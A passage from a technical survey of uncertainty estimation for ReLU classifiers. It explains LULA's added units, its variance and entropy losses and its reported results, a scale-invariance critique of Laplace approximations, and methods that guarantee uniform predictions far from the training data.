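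Daxberger and colleagues list LULA among several ways to tune a Laplace approximation. Two of the others choose the prior variance that maximizes either the probability of held-out labels or the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. Neither method needs outliers, but both methods tune only this one number.

### Adding units that leave the output unchanged

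LULA adds $m_l$ units to hidden layer $l$ of a trained network. The weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ and the constants $b^{(l)}$ of that layer grow to

$$\begin{bmatrix} W^{(l)} & 0 \\ P^{(l)} & Q^{(l)} \end{bmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} b^{(l)} \\ s^{(l)} \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row of blocks computes the original units, and the bottom row computes the new ones. New units receive input from the original units of the previous layer through $P^{(l)}$ and from its new units through $Q^{(l)}$, and $s^{(l)}$ holds their constants. The block of zeros stops the new units from affecting any original unit in the next layer. The output layer gets no new units, and its matrix becomes $(W^{(L)}, 0)$. In a convolutional network, the new units are extra channels.

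The enlarged network has the same output as the original for every input (part (a) of Proposition 1 in the paper). The proof goes layer by layer. The input is the same in both networks, so the original units of the first hidden layer keep their values. If the original units of one layer keep their values, those of the next layer do too, because the weights from the new units to them are zero. For example, if an original hidden unit has a value of 3 and a weight of 2 to the logit, and a new unit has a value of 10, the logit is $2 \times 3 + 0 \times 10 = 6$, as before. The proof holds for any values of $P$, $Q$ and $s$, so training can adjust these free parameters without changing the output.

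The zero weights matter to a Laplace approximation because they are uncertain under the weight posterior, like all the other weights. In the example, a draw from the posterior might set the last weight to 0.1 instead of 0, which would make the logit 7. Part (b) of the proposition concerns how the free parameters enter the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a zero weight in the output layer depends on the value of the new unit, which is a nonlinear function of the free parameters. The free parameters therefore generally affect the curvature of the loss and, through it, the covariance.

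### Why the new units can only add variance

Proposition 2 covers a network with one output and a diagonal posterior, in which every weight varies independently. The output variance is then a sum with one term per weight: the squared gradient of the output with respect to that weight, times the weight's variance. The new units leave the original weights' terms unchanged and add terms for the new weights. No term can be negative, so the enlarged network's output variance is at least as large as the original's on every input.

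The same is true for the full covariance. Let the Hessian of the enlarged network have a block $A$ for the original weights, a block $C$ for the new ones and a block $B$ linking them, and let $\widehat g$ be the gradient with respect to the new weights. By a standard identity for block matrices, the new output variance is

$$g^\top A^{-1} g + r^\top \big(C - B^\top A^{-1} B\big)^{-1} r, \qquad r = \widehat g - B^\top A^{-1} g$$

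The first term is the original variance, and the second cannot be negative.

Added variance is useful only if it occurs mainly on outliers. On a toy dataset, the paper shows that untrained units raise uncertainty without adapting it to the data, and that training the units adapts it.

### How one unit can single out outliers

Suppose a two-class network has an extra unit in its last hidden layer, with value $u(x)$ and outgoing weight $c = 0$. The gradient of the logit is $u(x)$ with respect to $c$ and zero with respect to the unit's incoming weights, because their effect on the logit is multiplied by $c$. With a diagonal posterior, the unit therefore adds $u(x)^2$ times the variance of $c$ to the output variance.

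The variance of $c$ is the reciprocal of a curvature with two parts, the prior precision $\lambda$ and a contribution from every training input $x_n$. If $p_n$ is the probability that the network gives to the first class, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is $p_n(1-p_n)$. Together, these give

$$\text{added variance at } x = \frac{u(x)^2}{\lambda + \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,u(x_n)^2}$$

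Suppose an outlier has a logit of 4, the prior precision is 1, and the original weights contribute no variance. If the unit equals 10 on the outlier and 0 on all training data, it adds a variance of 100, and confidence on the outlier falls from 0.982 to 0.653. If it still equals 10 on the outlier but equals 1 on 1,000 training inputs that each have a curvature of 0.1, the denominator rises from 1 to 101. The unit then adds a variance of about 1, and confidence falls only to 0.968.

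A useful unit therefore outputs large values on outliers and zero or nearly zero on the training data. ReLU units work well here because they output exactly zero on one side of a hyperplane. One unit is enough if a hyperplane separates the outliers from the inliers in the unit's input features. If the two overlap completely in those features, no setting of the free parameters can separate them.

The curvature also depends on the network's confidence. A value of 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of about 89%. At 99.9% the curvature is only 0.001, so the 1,000 training inputs would contribute 1 instead of 100, and the unit would add a variance of about 50 on the outlier and 0.5 on the training inputs. A very confident network thus constrains the new weights less, although the ratio between outlier and inlier variance is still 100 to 1.

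### The variance loss and the training procedure

The loss of October 2020 is the mean output variance on inliers minus the mean output variance on outliers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LULA}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{in}}} v(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{out}}} v(x)$$

With several classes, $v(x)$ is the sum of the variances of all the logits. Without the first term, training could lower the loss by making the network uncertain about everything. The procedure is:

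1. Add the units to a trained network, with the zero blocks in place, and draw the free parameters at random from a Gaussian.
2. Take a batch of held-out inliers and a batch of training outliers.
3. Estimate the covariance of the weight posterior at the current weights.
4. Compute the loss and its gradient, including the part of the gradient that runs through the covariance.
5. Set the gradient to zero for the original weights and for the zero blocks, then update the free parameters.
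6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of epochs.
7. Fit a final Laplace approximation to the enlarged network, and average its predictions over the posterior.

Step 5 is gradient masking. Without it, training would change the original weights whenever that lowered the loss, and it would make the zeros nonzero, so the new units would affect the predictions. Masking the gradient is not enough if the optimiser applies weight decay, which shrinks the original weights even when their gradient is zero. The network's logits before and after training should agree up to rounding error, so comparing them catches such mistakes.

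Computing an accurate covariance in step 3 would require a pass over the whole dataset at every update, so Kristiadi and colleagues use a diagonal Fisher information matrix from a single batch instead. The Fisher matrix measures curvature by the average squared gradient of the log probability, and its diagonal has one entry per weight. Because these entries are computed from gradients, step 4 has to differentiate the gradients again, which common software libraries support. If step 4 treated the covariance as a constant, training would still reward large values on outliers, but the gradient would omit the effect of activity on the training data, which reduces the variance of the outgoing weight.

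The final approximation in step 7 is more accurate than the one used in training. Daxberger and colleagues found that diagonal covariances predict significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones, and no experiment in the 2021 version of LULA uses a diagonal posterior for the final predictions. Only the test results can show whether what the units learn in training carries over to the final approximation.

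In the 2021 experiments, adding 512 units to an image classifier and training them for ten epochs on 2,000 inliers took only 21 to 23 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Variance has no upper limit

The variance loss has no minimum if some unit is zero on all inliers and positive on an outlier. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by ten multiplies its value by ten and the variance it adds by a hundred. In the example above, the added variance would rise from 100 to 10,000 without affecting the inliers, and repeating the step would raise it without limit. The result of training then depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs. If a unit is also active on the training data, the variance it adds levels off as its incoming weights grow. The unit that equals 1 on 1,000 training inputs adds at most 1 to the outlier's variance, however large its incoming weights are.

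The variance loss can also raise the variance of the wrong outliers. Suppose two outliers both have a logit of 4. Output variances of 200 and 0 have the same mean as 100 and 100, so the loss is the same. But the first pair gives confidences of 61% and 98%, while the second gives 65% for both. Training may keep raising the variance of an outlier that already has low confidence while another remains at 98%.

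For classification, the 2021 version replaces the variance with the entropy of the averaged prediction:

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c$$

The loss is the mean entropy on inliers minus the mean entropy on outliers. Entropy cannot exceed $\log K$, the value for a uniform prediction, so extra variance barely lowers the loss once an outlier's prediction is nearly uniform. In the example with two outliers, the mean entropy is 0.65 when both have a variance of 100 but only 0.38 when one has all the variance. Shifts shared by all the logits also don't affect the entropy, though they count fully toward the summed variance.

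The variance loss is defensible in practice. In classification, excess variance does little direct harm because it only moves an outlier's predicted class probabilities closer to uniform. Training for a limited number of epochs keeps the weights finite, and one can use a validation set to detect when confidence on inliers begins to suffer. The variance is also easier to compute because it doesn't require averaging class probabilities. For a toy regression example, the 2021 version keeps the variance because it can't fall below zero. The entropy of a continuous prediction has no lower limit, so training could reduce the loss indefinitely by making predictions on inliers ever more precise.

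### Results of the October 2020 version

In October 2020 the training outliers for images were noise images made by the recipe of Hein and colleagues. The paper varies the number of added units and reports mean maximum confidence on validation data. A dash marks a run that failed:

| Classifier and inputs | 64 added units | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, inliers | 96.9% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 81.3% |
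| MNIST, outliers | 21.5% | 17.4% | 17.1% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10, inliers | 88.9% | 85.1% | 62.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10, outliers | 24.1% | 18.2% | 17.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100, inliers | 42.5% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, outliers | 6.3% | – | – | – |

Adding more units soon did more harm than good. On CIFAR-10, going from 128 to 256 units lowered confidence on outliers by only half a point but lowered confidence on inliers by 22.6 points. With still more units, the Hessian became so badly conditioned that numerical errors kept it from being inverted. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend a small number of units, such as 64, and suggest that also tuning the prior precision might prevent these failures.

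Even with 64 units, the CIFAR-100 classifier was underconfident, with an average confidence of 42.5% on validation inliers and an accuracy of 51.3% on the test set. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence, 88.9%, was close to its accuracy, 89.5%.

Adding the units lowered accuracy slightly, although they leave the output unchanged under Proposition 1. With the same Laplace approximation, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 89.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.2% to 51.3% on CIFAR-100. The paper attributes the differences to approximations such as averaging over a limited number of draws. Even exact averaging could change the top class when there are three or more classes, because the proposition covers only a single pass with the trained weights. Suppose three logits are 1, 0.9 and 0.8 at the trained weights, and only the third varies, taking the value 4.8 in half the draws and −3.2 in the other half.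 The first class has the highest logit at the trained weights, but after averaging it has a probability of 27% and the third class has 48%.

The 2020 version also includes a comparison on MNIST with a prior network, a classifier trained on outliers to predict a whole distribution over class probabilities. The table gives confidence on the outliers, followed by AUROC:

| Test outliers | Prior network: confidence | LULA: confidence | Prior network: AUROC | LULA: AUROC |
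|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 74.5% | 71.4% | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 58.5% | 49.4% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Smooth noise | 10.5% | 22.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Uniform noise | 61.0% | 33.8% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

LULA detected the outliers slightly better, but a network trained on noise was still 71% confident on letters. Noise shares few features with handwriting, so a unit that responds to noise may well be inactive on letters and therefore add no variance.

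### Results of the 2021 version

The 2021 experiments use a larger classifier, a WideResNet-16-4, and downscaled ImageNet photographs as training outliers. The Laplace approximation and the new units apply to the last layer only. Kristiadi and colleagues set aside 2,000 images from each test set as inlier validation data, tried between 32 and 1,024 units, and kept the number with the lowest loss on that data.

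They added the units to three starting points. The first is a plain Laplace approximation whose prior variance comes from the weight decay used in training. The second has its prior variance tuned on the same outliers, and the third is a network trained with Outlier Exposure on them. The table gives the average FPR95 over six outlier datasets, where lower is better:

| Starting point | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
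|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Laplace | 4.9% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 78.3% |
| Plain Laplace with LULA | 5.8% | 21.1% | 39.5% | 71.9% |
| Tuned prior variance | 5.8% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 75.4% |
| Tuned prior variance with LULA | 4.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% | 68.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | 5.5% | 1.7% | 27.4% | 59.6% |
| Outlier Exposure with LULA | 5.1% | 1.7% | 26.7% | 58.5% |

LULA did better than the plain approximation on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from uniform noise, an easy kind of outlier. FPR95 on uniform noise fell from 73.9% to 31.3%, while the average over the other five outlier datasets fell only from 43.5% to 41.2%. On MNIST, the average got worse because FPR95 on smoothed noise rose from 0.1% to 9.4%, although detection of clothing and Japanese characters improved.

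Tuning the prior variance alone gave 23.7% on CIFAR-10, far better than the 39.5% from LULA's trained units, even though the prior variance is a single number that gives only coarse control. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LULA, because its units first had to compensate for an untuned prior variance that may have been much too small. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, LULA did slightly better than the tuned prior. Combining the two gave a lower average than tuning alone on every dataset, though the 0.8-point difference on CIFAR-10 is about the size of the variation between runs.

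Outlier Exposure uses the same outliers more effectively when one can train the whole network. It beat plain Laplace with LULA on all four datasets, by 19 points on SVHN, and adding LULA to Outlier Exposure changed FPR95 by about one point at most. An ensemble of five networks, which needs no outliers, also beat plain Laplace with LULA on every dataset except CIFAR-10. The reason to use LULA is that it can be applied to an already trained classifier in less than half a minute.

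The effects on confidence are more mixed. Each cell gives average confidence on inliers and then on outliers:

| Starting point | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Laplace | 99.7%, 78.7% | 98.5%, 72.1% | 96.9%, 70.7% | 80.4%, 53.4% |
| Plain Laplace with LULA | 98.3%, 46.0% | 97.5%, 60.9% | 96.2%, 63.8% | 72.6%, 41.0% |
| Tuned prior variance | 99.3%, 61.0% | 91.8%, 47.3% | 90.6%, 42.8% | 75.7%, 46.5% |
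| Tuned prior variance with LULA | 99.2%, 56.9% | 95.9%, 52.1% | 83.4%, 35.1% | 63.8%, 33.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.4%, 35.2% | 98.4%, 18.0% | 97.3%, 53.4% | 86.5%, 51.8% |
| Outlier Exposure with LULA | 71.5%, 22.6% | 98.4%, 20.1% | 97.0%, 52.0% | 81.2%, 44.5% |

Starting from plain Laplace, LULA lowered confidence on outliers much more than on inliers. From the other starting points, it sometimes lowered confidence on inliers by a large amount. Adding the units to a network trained with Outlier Exposure reduced confidence on MNIST digits from 99.4% to 71.5%. With a tuned prior variance, confidence on CIFAR-10 fell to 83.4%, below the 95.0% accuracy this classifier reaches with ordinary training.

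On SVHN, confidence on outliers rose slightly for two of the starting points, from 47.3% to 52.1% for one and from 18.0% to 20.1% for the other. For the first, confidence on inliers also rose, from 91.8% to 95.9%. Units that only add variance should lower confidence, so some other setting, such as the prior variance, may also have differed between the two runs.

The 2021 version also reports the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. LULA reduced the ECE of plain Laplace from 9.3% to 3.3% on SVHN, from 10.9% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 7.0% to 5.3% on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 12.6% to 14.8% on MNIST. According to the paper, a classifier with almost perfect accuracy can be overconfident and still have a low ECE, so lowering its confidence raises the ECE.

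These figures need caution because some are too high for the usual definition of ECE, which weights each group of predictions by its size. Under that definition, ECE cannot exceed the error rate plus the average amount by which confidence falls short of 100%. For plain Laplace on MNIST both are 0.3%, which limits ECE to 0.6%, far below the reported 12.6%. The calculation evidently gave much more weight to small groups of uncertain predictions. As a simpler check, the gap between average confidence and accuracy fell with LULA from 1.4 to 0.4 points on SVHN, from 1.9 to 1.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.6 to 3.0 on CIFAR-100, and rose from zero to 1.3 on MNIST. These changes are in the same direction as those in the paper, but they are small.

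LULA also improved uncertainty estimates on altered inliers. On rotated MNIST digits, it did better than plain Laplace and the ensemble on every measure reported. On CIFAR-10 photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, it did better than plain Laplace and roughly matched the ensemble.

### Enormous deviations in regression

In regression, the output variance is itself the measure of uncertainty. Both versions of the paper test LULA on small tables of measurements from a public collection, with a network of 50 hidden units and 50 added ones. They standardise the data and draw the training outliers uniformly between −10 and 10 in every input dimension. The table shows the average standard deviation of the predictions for four of the seven datasets:

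| Dataset | Test inliers: Laplace | With LULA | Outliers: Laplace | With LULA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1.26 | 1.37 | 223 | 378 |
| Concrete | 10.44 | 16.89 | 30,899 | 83,241 |
| Power | 2.85 | 3.20 | 4,149 | 221,288 |
| Wine | 1.15 | 1.22 | 187 | 21,383 |

Deviations rose on outliers in all seven datasets. They usually rose only slightly on inliers, but they grew by 62% on inliers in the concrete data. The log probability of held-out values hardly changed in most cases.

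The deviations on outliers are of little use as estimates of error. On the power data, the average outlier has a deviation about 69,000 times that of the average inlier, which marks the input as unfamiliar but gives no realistic range for the answer. The variance loss does not prevent such values, because a larger deviation on an outlier always lowers the loss.

The test is also easy, because Kristiadi and colleagues drew the test outliers from the same uniform distribution as the training outliers, and plain Laplace already gave deviations at least five times as large on them as on inliers. The results show that training achieved the loss's objective, but they are not evidence about other kinds of outlier.

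### Different variances for the same function

LULA works because networks that compute the same function can have different output variances under a Laplace approximation. Training selects weights that keep the output the same but whose curvature gives better uncertainty estimates.

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, treat the same kind of freedom as a "structural defect". Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling changes the curvature of the loss but not the Gaussian prior, so the balance between the two shifts. They argue that a quantity that changes in this way describes a particular setting of the weights rather than the function the network has learned.

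Their smallest example is a regression network with one input, $f(x) = c\max(0, ax)$, whose prior precision they choose by marginal likelihood. With $a = c = 1$, one training input at $x = 1$ and a noise variance of 1, their formula gives a prior precision of 0.41, and the output variance at the training input is 0.83. Setting $a = 3$ and $c = 1/3$ leaves the function unchanged, but the prior precision falls to 0.11 and the output variance rises to 0.99.

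The effect can be much larger in real classifiers. Pal and Rai made 20 rescaled copies of one network trained on Fashion-MNIST, all with the same logits up to rounding error. The largest selected prior precision was four times the smallest, and the predicted probability of a class differed between copies by up to 26 percentage points. They also rescaled a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 with a last-layer Laplace approximation, the kind LULA used in 2021, and average confidence fell from 81% to 56%.

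The argument also applies to LULA, although it is not in the LULA paper. A new unit's outgoing weights are zero and stay zero when divided by $\alpha$, so multiplying its incoming weights by any positive $\alpha$ does not change the function. With $\alpha = 10$ and the same data and prior, the unit from the earlier example adds a variance of 10,000 instead of 100, and confidence on the outlier falls from 65% to 52%.

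Calling the result a posterior has a further problem. A Laplace approximation assumes that the trained weights are at a peak, where the slope of the loss is zero. The free parameters have no effect on the output, so only the weight penalty in the training loss depends on them, and its slope is zero only when they are all zero. At any useful setting of the new units, the Gaussian's centre is therefore not a peak of the enlarged network's posterior. Pal and Rai cite a 2023 paper by Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, two of whom had earlier helped create LULA, for the wider argument that quantities based on the Hessian become inconsistent when one changes the parametrisation and ignores how this changes distances between weights.

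Pal and Rai's remedy is to rescale every hidden unit to a standard form before fitting the Laplace approximation. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the form. At 0 the incoming weights of each unit have length 1, at 0.5 the incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, and at 1 the outgoing weights have length 1. Copies of a network that differ only by such rescaling then give the same result. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the procedure also reduced underconfidence, raising average confidence from 53% to 64% at an accuracy of 77%. It does not work for whole networks with normalisation layers, because these layers break the rescaling symmetry.

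LULA's units do not fit this scheme, because their outgoing weights have length zero and rescaling cannot change that. Only the form with $\gamma = 0$ makes sense for them. It would fix the length of a unit's incoming weights but leave their direction free, so the unit could still respond to outliers and not to inliers. It would also limit how much variance one unit can add to the output for a given input, which the 2020 loss does not do. Nobody appears to have tried combining this form with LULA.

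A defender of LULA can reply that its training chooses among equivalent weights by their effect on held-out inliers and on outliers, whereas random rescaling changes the uncertainty for no reason. On this view, the method works if it lowers confidence on new outliers, whether or not the Gaussian describes a true posterior. There is also evidence that the defect seldom causes trouble unless someone deliberately rescales the weights. When Pal and Rai retrained the Fashion-MNIST network several times, the logarithm of the selected prior precision had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.356 under rescaling. Ordinary training evidently ends at a similar scale each time. Their remedy also made almost no difference to the confidence of the ResNet-50 as originally trained.

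The reply justifies using LULA to learn where to be uncertain, but not treating the added variance as a measure of how much the training data leave undetermined, because that variance partly depends on the outliers and the length of training. The prior variance should stay fixed once the units have been trained. Selecting it again by marginal likelihood would change the output variance set by training, and the marginal likelihood depends on the scale of the new units' weights. Anyone who changes the prior variance has to measure confidence on inliers and outliers again.

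## What can be guaranteed far from the training data

A ReLU network becomes almost certain of its prediction as its input is scaled up, regardless of its training data. Averaging over a weight posterior reduces this confidence because the output variance also grows with the scale. With a Gaussian posterior, confidence levels off below 100%, though usually above the level of a uniform prediction. Later designs provably make the network uncertain, or make it label the input an outlier, once the input is far enough from the training data.

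### The ratio of logit to output variance

Consider a two-class network with a single logit. Far enough along a ray, the scaled input $\alpha x$ stays in one affine region, where the logit is $\alpha\,u \cdot x + c$. The slope $u$ and the constant $c$ both depend on the weights. A small change in a weight changes the slope slightly, and the effect on the logit grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The gradient of the logit with respect to the weights is therefore

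$$g(\alpha x) = \alpha\,J^\top x + \nabla_\theta\, c$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the slope with respect to the weights. The output variance, $g^\top \Sigma\, g$, grows with the square of $\alpha$. To get the confidence, one divides the logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, which grows linearly like the logit itself, so the ratio settles:

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{|f(\alpha x)|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v(\alpha x)/8}} = \frac{|u\cdot x|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,(J^\top x)^\top \Sigma\,(J^\top x)}}$$

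Suppose the logit at scale $a$ is $2a$ and its variance is $d\,a^2$. The ratio tends to $2/\sqrt{\pi d/8}$, which gives these confidences:

| Scale $a$ | No variance | $d = 4$ | $d = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10 | over 0.9999 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

With $d = 4$, confidence still rises as the input moves away from the training data, but it approaches a limit of 0.83. Ten times as much variance lowers the limit to 0.62. No finite $d$ lowers it to 0.5, the confidence of a uniform prediction over two classes.

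Each draw from the posterior is an ordinary ReLU network, so almost every draw becomes certain far from the data. The averaged probability of a class therefore tends to the share of draws that favor it. With $d = 4$, the logit's mean and standard deviation are both $2a$, so it is positive in 84% of draws, close to the 83% from the approximate formula. The prediction would be uniform only if the draws split evenly between the classes, which a Gaussian posterior does not ensure.

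### The bound for a Gaussian posterior

In "Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit", Kristiadi and colleagues derive an upper bound on this limit that holds in every direction. If all the weights have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \text{confidence}(\alpha x) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{s_{\min}(J)\,\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

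Here $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which is the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain. The smallest singular value of $J$, $s_{\min}(J)$, measures how little a change in the weights can alter the slope. A similar bound holds when only the last layer's weights $w$ are uncertain. If their mean is $\mu$, the bound is $\sigma\big(\lVert\mu\rVert / \sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}\big)$. The phrase "just a bit" in the title refers to this result, because a posterior over one layer is enough to give such a bound.

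The theorem assumes two classes, a network with at least as many weights as inputs, a logit that is linear in the weights, and the approximate formula for confidence. The Gaussian does not have to be a true posterior. Once the input has entered the last region, confidence also stays at or below its limit if the network has no constants $b$, but it can approach the limit from above if the network has them.

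The bound on confidence can be too loose to help. For a last layer whose mean weights have length 1, it is 0.83 if the smallest variance is 1, 0.994 if it is 0.1, and over 0.9999 if it is 0.01. Under a Laplace approximation, the smallest variance cannot exceed $1/h_{\max}$, however large the prior variance is, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the loss on the training data. The bound therefore stays loose if the data constrain the weights tightly in even one direction. The true limit may be much lower than the bound, so one has to measure the limit.

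### Results on scaled noise

Kristiadi and colleagues first tested two-class problems, each made from the two classes of an image dataset that were hardest to tell apart. On uniform noise images multiplied by 100, ordinary networks had an average confidence of 98.8% to 100%, while a last-layer Laplace approximation lowered it to between 50.6% and 67.5%. The approximation also lowered confidence on real images by 19 to 28 points, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% on the MNIST pair.

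The theorem does not cover more than two classes, but the same experiment with all the classes and noise scaled by 2,000 gave similar results on three of four datasets. Average confidence with the last-layer approximation was 17.4% on CIFAR-10, 27.5% on SVHN and 5.9% on CIFAR-100. On MNIST it was 99.9%, with an AUROC of 9.6%, so nearly all the draws must have agreed on a class for each noise image. A Kronecker-factored approximation to all layers lowered average confidence on MNIST to 55.6% but raised it to 61.8% on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data, despite the last-layer approximation's failure on MNIST. The test also favoured these methods, because their prior variance had been tuned on unscaled noise of the same kind.

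The October 2020 version of LULA includes a test with noise scaled by 5,000. All the Laplace approximations in the table are Kronecker-factored, and the values are average confidence on the noise:

| Classifier | Plain network | Laplace | Prior tuned on held-out labels | Prior tuned on outliers | Laplace with LULA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 45.9% | 97.3% | 50.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 78.9% | 90.4% | 61.3% | 41.4% |
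| SVHN | 99.7% | 35.8% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 21.8% | 34.0% | 29.3% | 12.6% |

LULA roughly halved confidence on CIFAR-10 noise and raised the AUROC from 80.2% to 96.5%. It made no difference on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, confidence on the inliers also fell, from 57.3% to 44.3%, so part of the drop on outliers was a general loss of confidence. The AUROC still rose from 93.5% to 97.3%.

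None of these values reaches the uniform level, which is 10% for the first three datasets and 1% for CIFAR-100. LULA cannot guarantee that level either. The output of an added ReLU unit grows linearly along a ray, so the variance it contributes grows quadratically, like the existing variance. LULA can increase $d$ in the example above, but it cannot make the variance grow faster than the square of the logit.

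On MNIST, tuning the prior variance on held-out labels made confidence on the noise much higher. This is unsurprising, because the labels of inliers give no reason to prefer more variance elsewhere. Kristiadi and colleagues also tested an ensemble of separately trained networks, whose confidence was 75.9% on MNIST noise and 41.2% on CIFAR-10 noise. Each network becomes certain far from the training data, so the ensemble's low confidence comes from disagreement about the class.

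### Infinitely many ReLU features

Predictions become uniform only if the variance grows faster than the square of the scale. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding infinitely many ReLU units to a trained Bayesian network. As in LULA, the new units' outgoing weights have zero mean, so they add variance without changing the mean logits. Unlike LULA's units, they have fixed positions and need no training.

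With one input, the units are $\max(0, x - c)$, with thresholds $c$ spaced evenly along the positive axis. Their outgoing weights are independent, and each weight's variance shrinks as the spacing gets finer, which keeps the total finite. In the limit, the added variance at $x$ is

$$\sigma^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{\sigma^2 x^3}{3}$$

Each unit adds variance that grows quadratically beyond its threshold. Inputs farther out activate more units, so the total added variance grows cubically. With finitely many units, growth would be quadratic again past the last threshold, because all of them would already be active. A mirrored set of units covers negative inputs. When the input has several dimensions, the method averages the added variance over them.

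Each of the $K$ class probabilities then provably tends to $1/K$ for every nonzero input and any number of classes. The proof uses the same linear approximation as before and a multiclass version of the confidence formula. The logits grow like $\alpha$ and the divisor like $\alpha^{3/2}$, so their ratio shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. One can also see this from the draws, because the method adds an independent random value with the same variance to every logit. Far away, these values outweigh everything else, so each class is equally likely to have the largest logit.

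The convergence can be slow. If the variance in the earlier example is $4a^2 + 0.01a^3$, confidence is 0.83 at a scale of 10, 0.70 at 1,000 and 0.53 at 100,000. A larger cubic term speeds up convergence but also adds more variance to inliers. On scaled-up real test images, a last-layer Laplace approximation did not reach uniform confidence and was furthest from it on MNIST, while the extended network reached it at fairly small scales.

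The method runs on an already trained network. A prediction needs one extra pass through the network, a few evaluations of the variance formula and one random value per class for each draw. The method assumes that the data are centred and scaled so that the added variance near them is negligible. The basic version therefore adds almost no uncertainty for outliers near the data.

The authors therefore also added infinitely many units to each hidden layer, where an outlier may lie far from the inliers even if its pixel values are ordinary. One number per layer sets how fast the variance grows. They tuned these numbers either on held-out labels alone or also on smoothed noise images. The table gives FPR95, averaged over five outlier datasets:

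| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| With the extension, tuned on labels | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| With the extension, tuned on labels and noise | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

Tuning on noise slightly worsened the match between confidence and accuracy on inliers. Tuning on photographs instead worsened it more but further improved outlier detection. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that a single number per layer cannot make variance high for outliers and low for nearby inliers.

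### Density models with wider outlier Gaussians

Another way to guarantee uniform predictions is to estimate how probable an input is under the inliers and under the outliers. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) combines an ordinary classifier with a density model for each. As in the optimal output for Outlier Exposure, the prediction is a mixture of the classifier's probabilities, with weight $w(x)$, and the uniform distribution. But here $w(x)$ is calculated from the two density models, so it is determined everywhere, even far from both datasets. Each model is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and every outlier Gaussian must be wider than every inlier Gaussian. Far from all the centres, the outlier density is therefore much higher than the inlier density, so $w(x)$ tends to zero and the prediction becomes uniform, however confident the classifier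 is.

With one Gaussian of each kind at the same centre, the required distance is easy to work out. Let $\sigma$ and $\theta$ be the widths of the inlier and outlier Gaussians, let $A$ be the ratio of their peak densities, and set $\lambda = 1$. No class probability exceeds $(1+\epsilon)/K$ if the distance $r$ from the centre satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{2\sigma^2\theta^2}{\theta^2-\sigma^2}\,\log\frac{(K-1)A}{\epsilon}$$

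With one input dimension, ten classes, an inlier width of 1 and an outlier width of 2, the ratio $A$ is 2. Confidence is then at most 15.8% at a distance of 3, and at most 11% at distances of 3.72 or more. If the inlier Gaussian were wider than the outlier Gaussian, $w$ would tend to one and the guarantee would fail. Meinke and Hein prove a similar result for whole mixtures, with extra terms for the distances between centres. During training, they keep every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest inlier Gaussian to ensure that the guarantee holds.

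The explicit distance is an advantage over the infinite-feature extension, whose theorem concerns only the limit. The method is harder to set up, because it needs a large collection of training outliers and trains the classifier and the density models together. Training used a learning rate of only 0.00001 and no weight decay for the Gaussians. The paper claims no loss of accuracy, but classification error rose from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100 and by at most 0.2 points on the other four datasets. The method detected ordinary outliers about as well as Outlier Exposure did.

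### A detector with negative output weights

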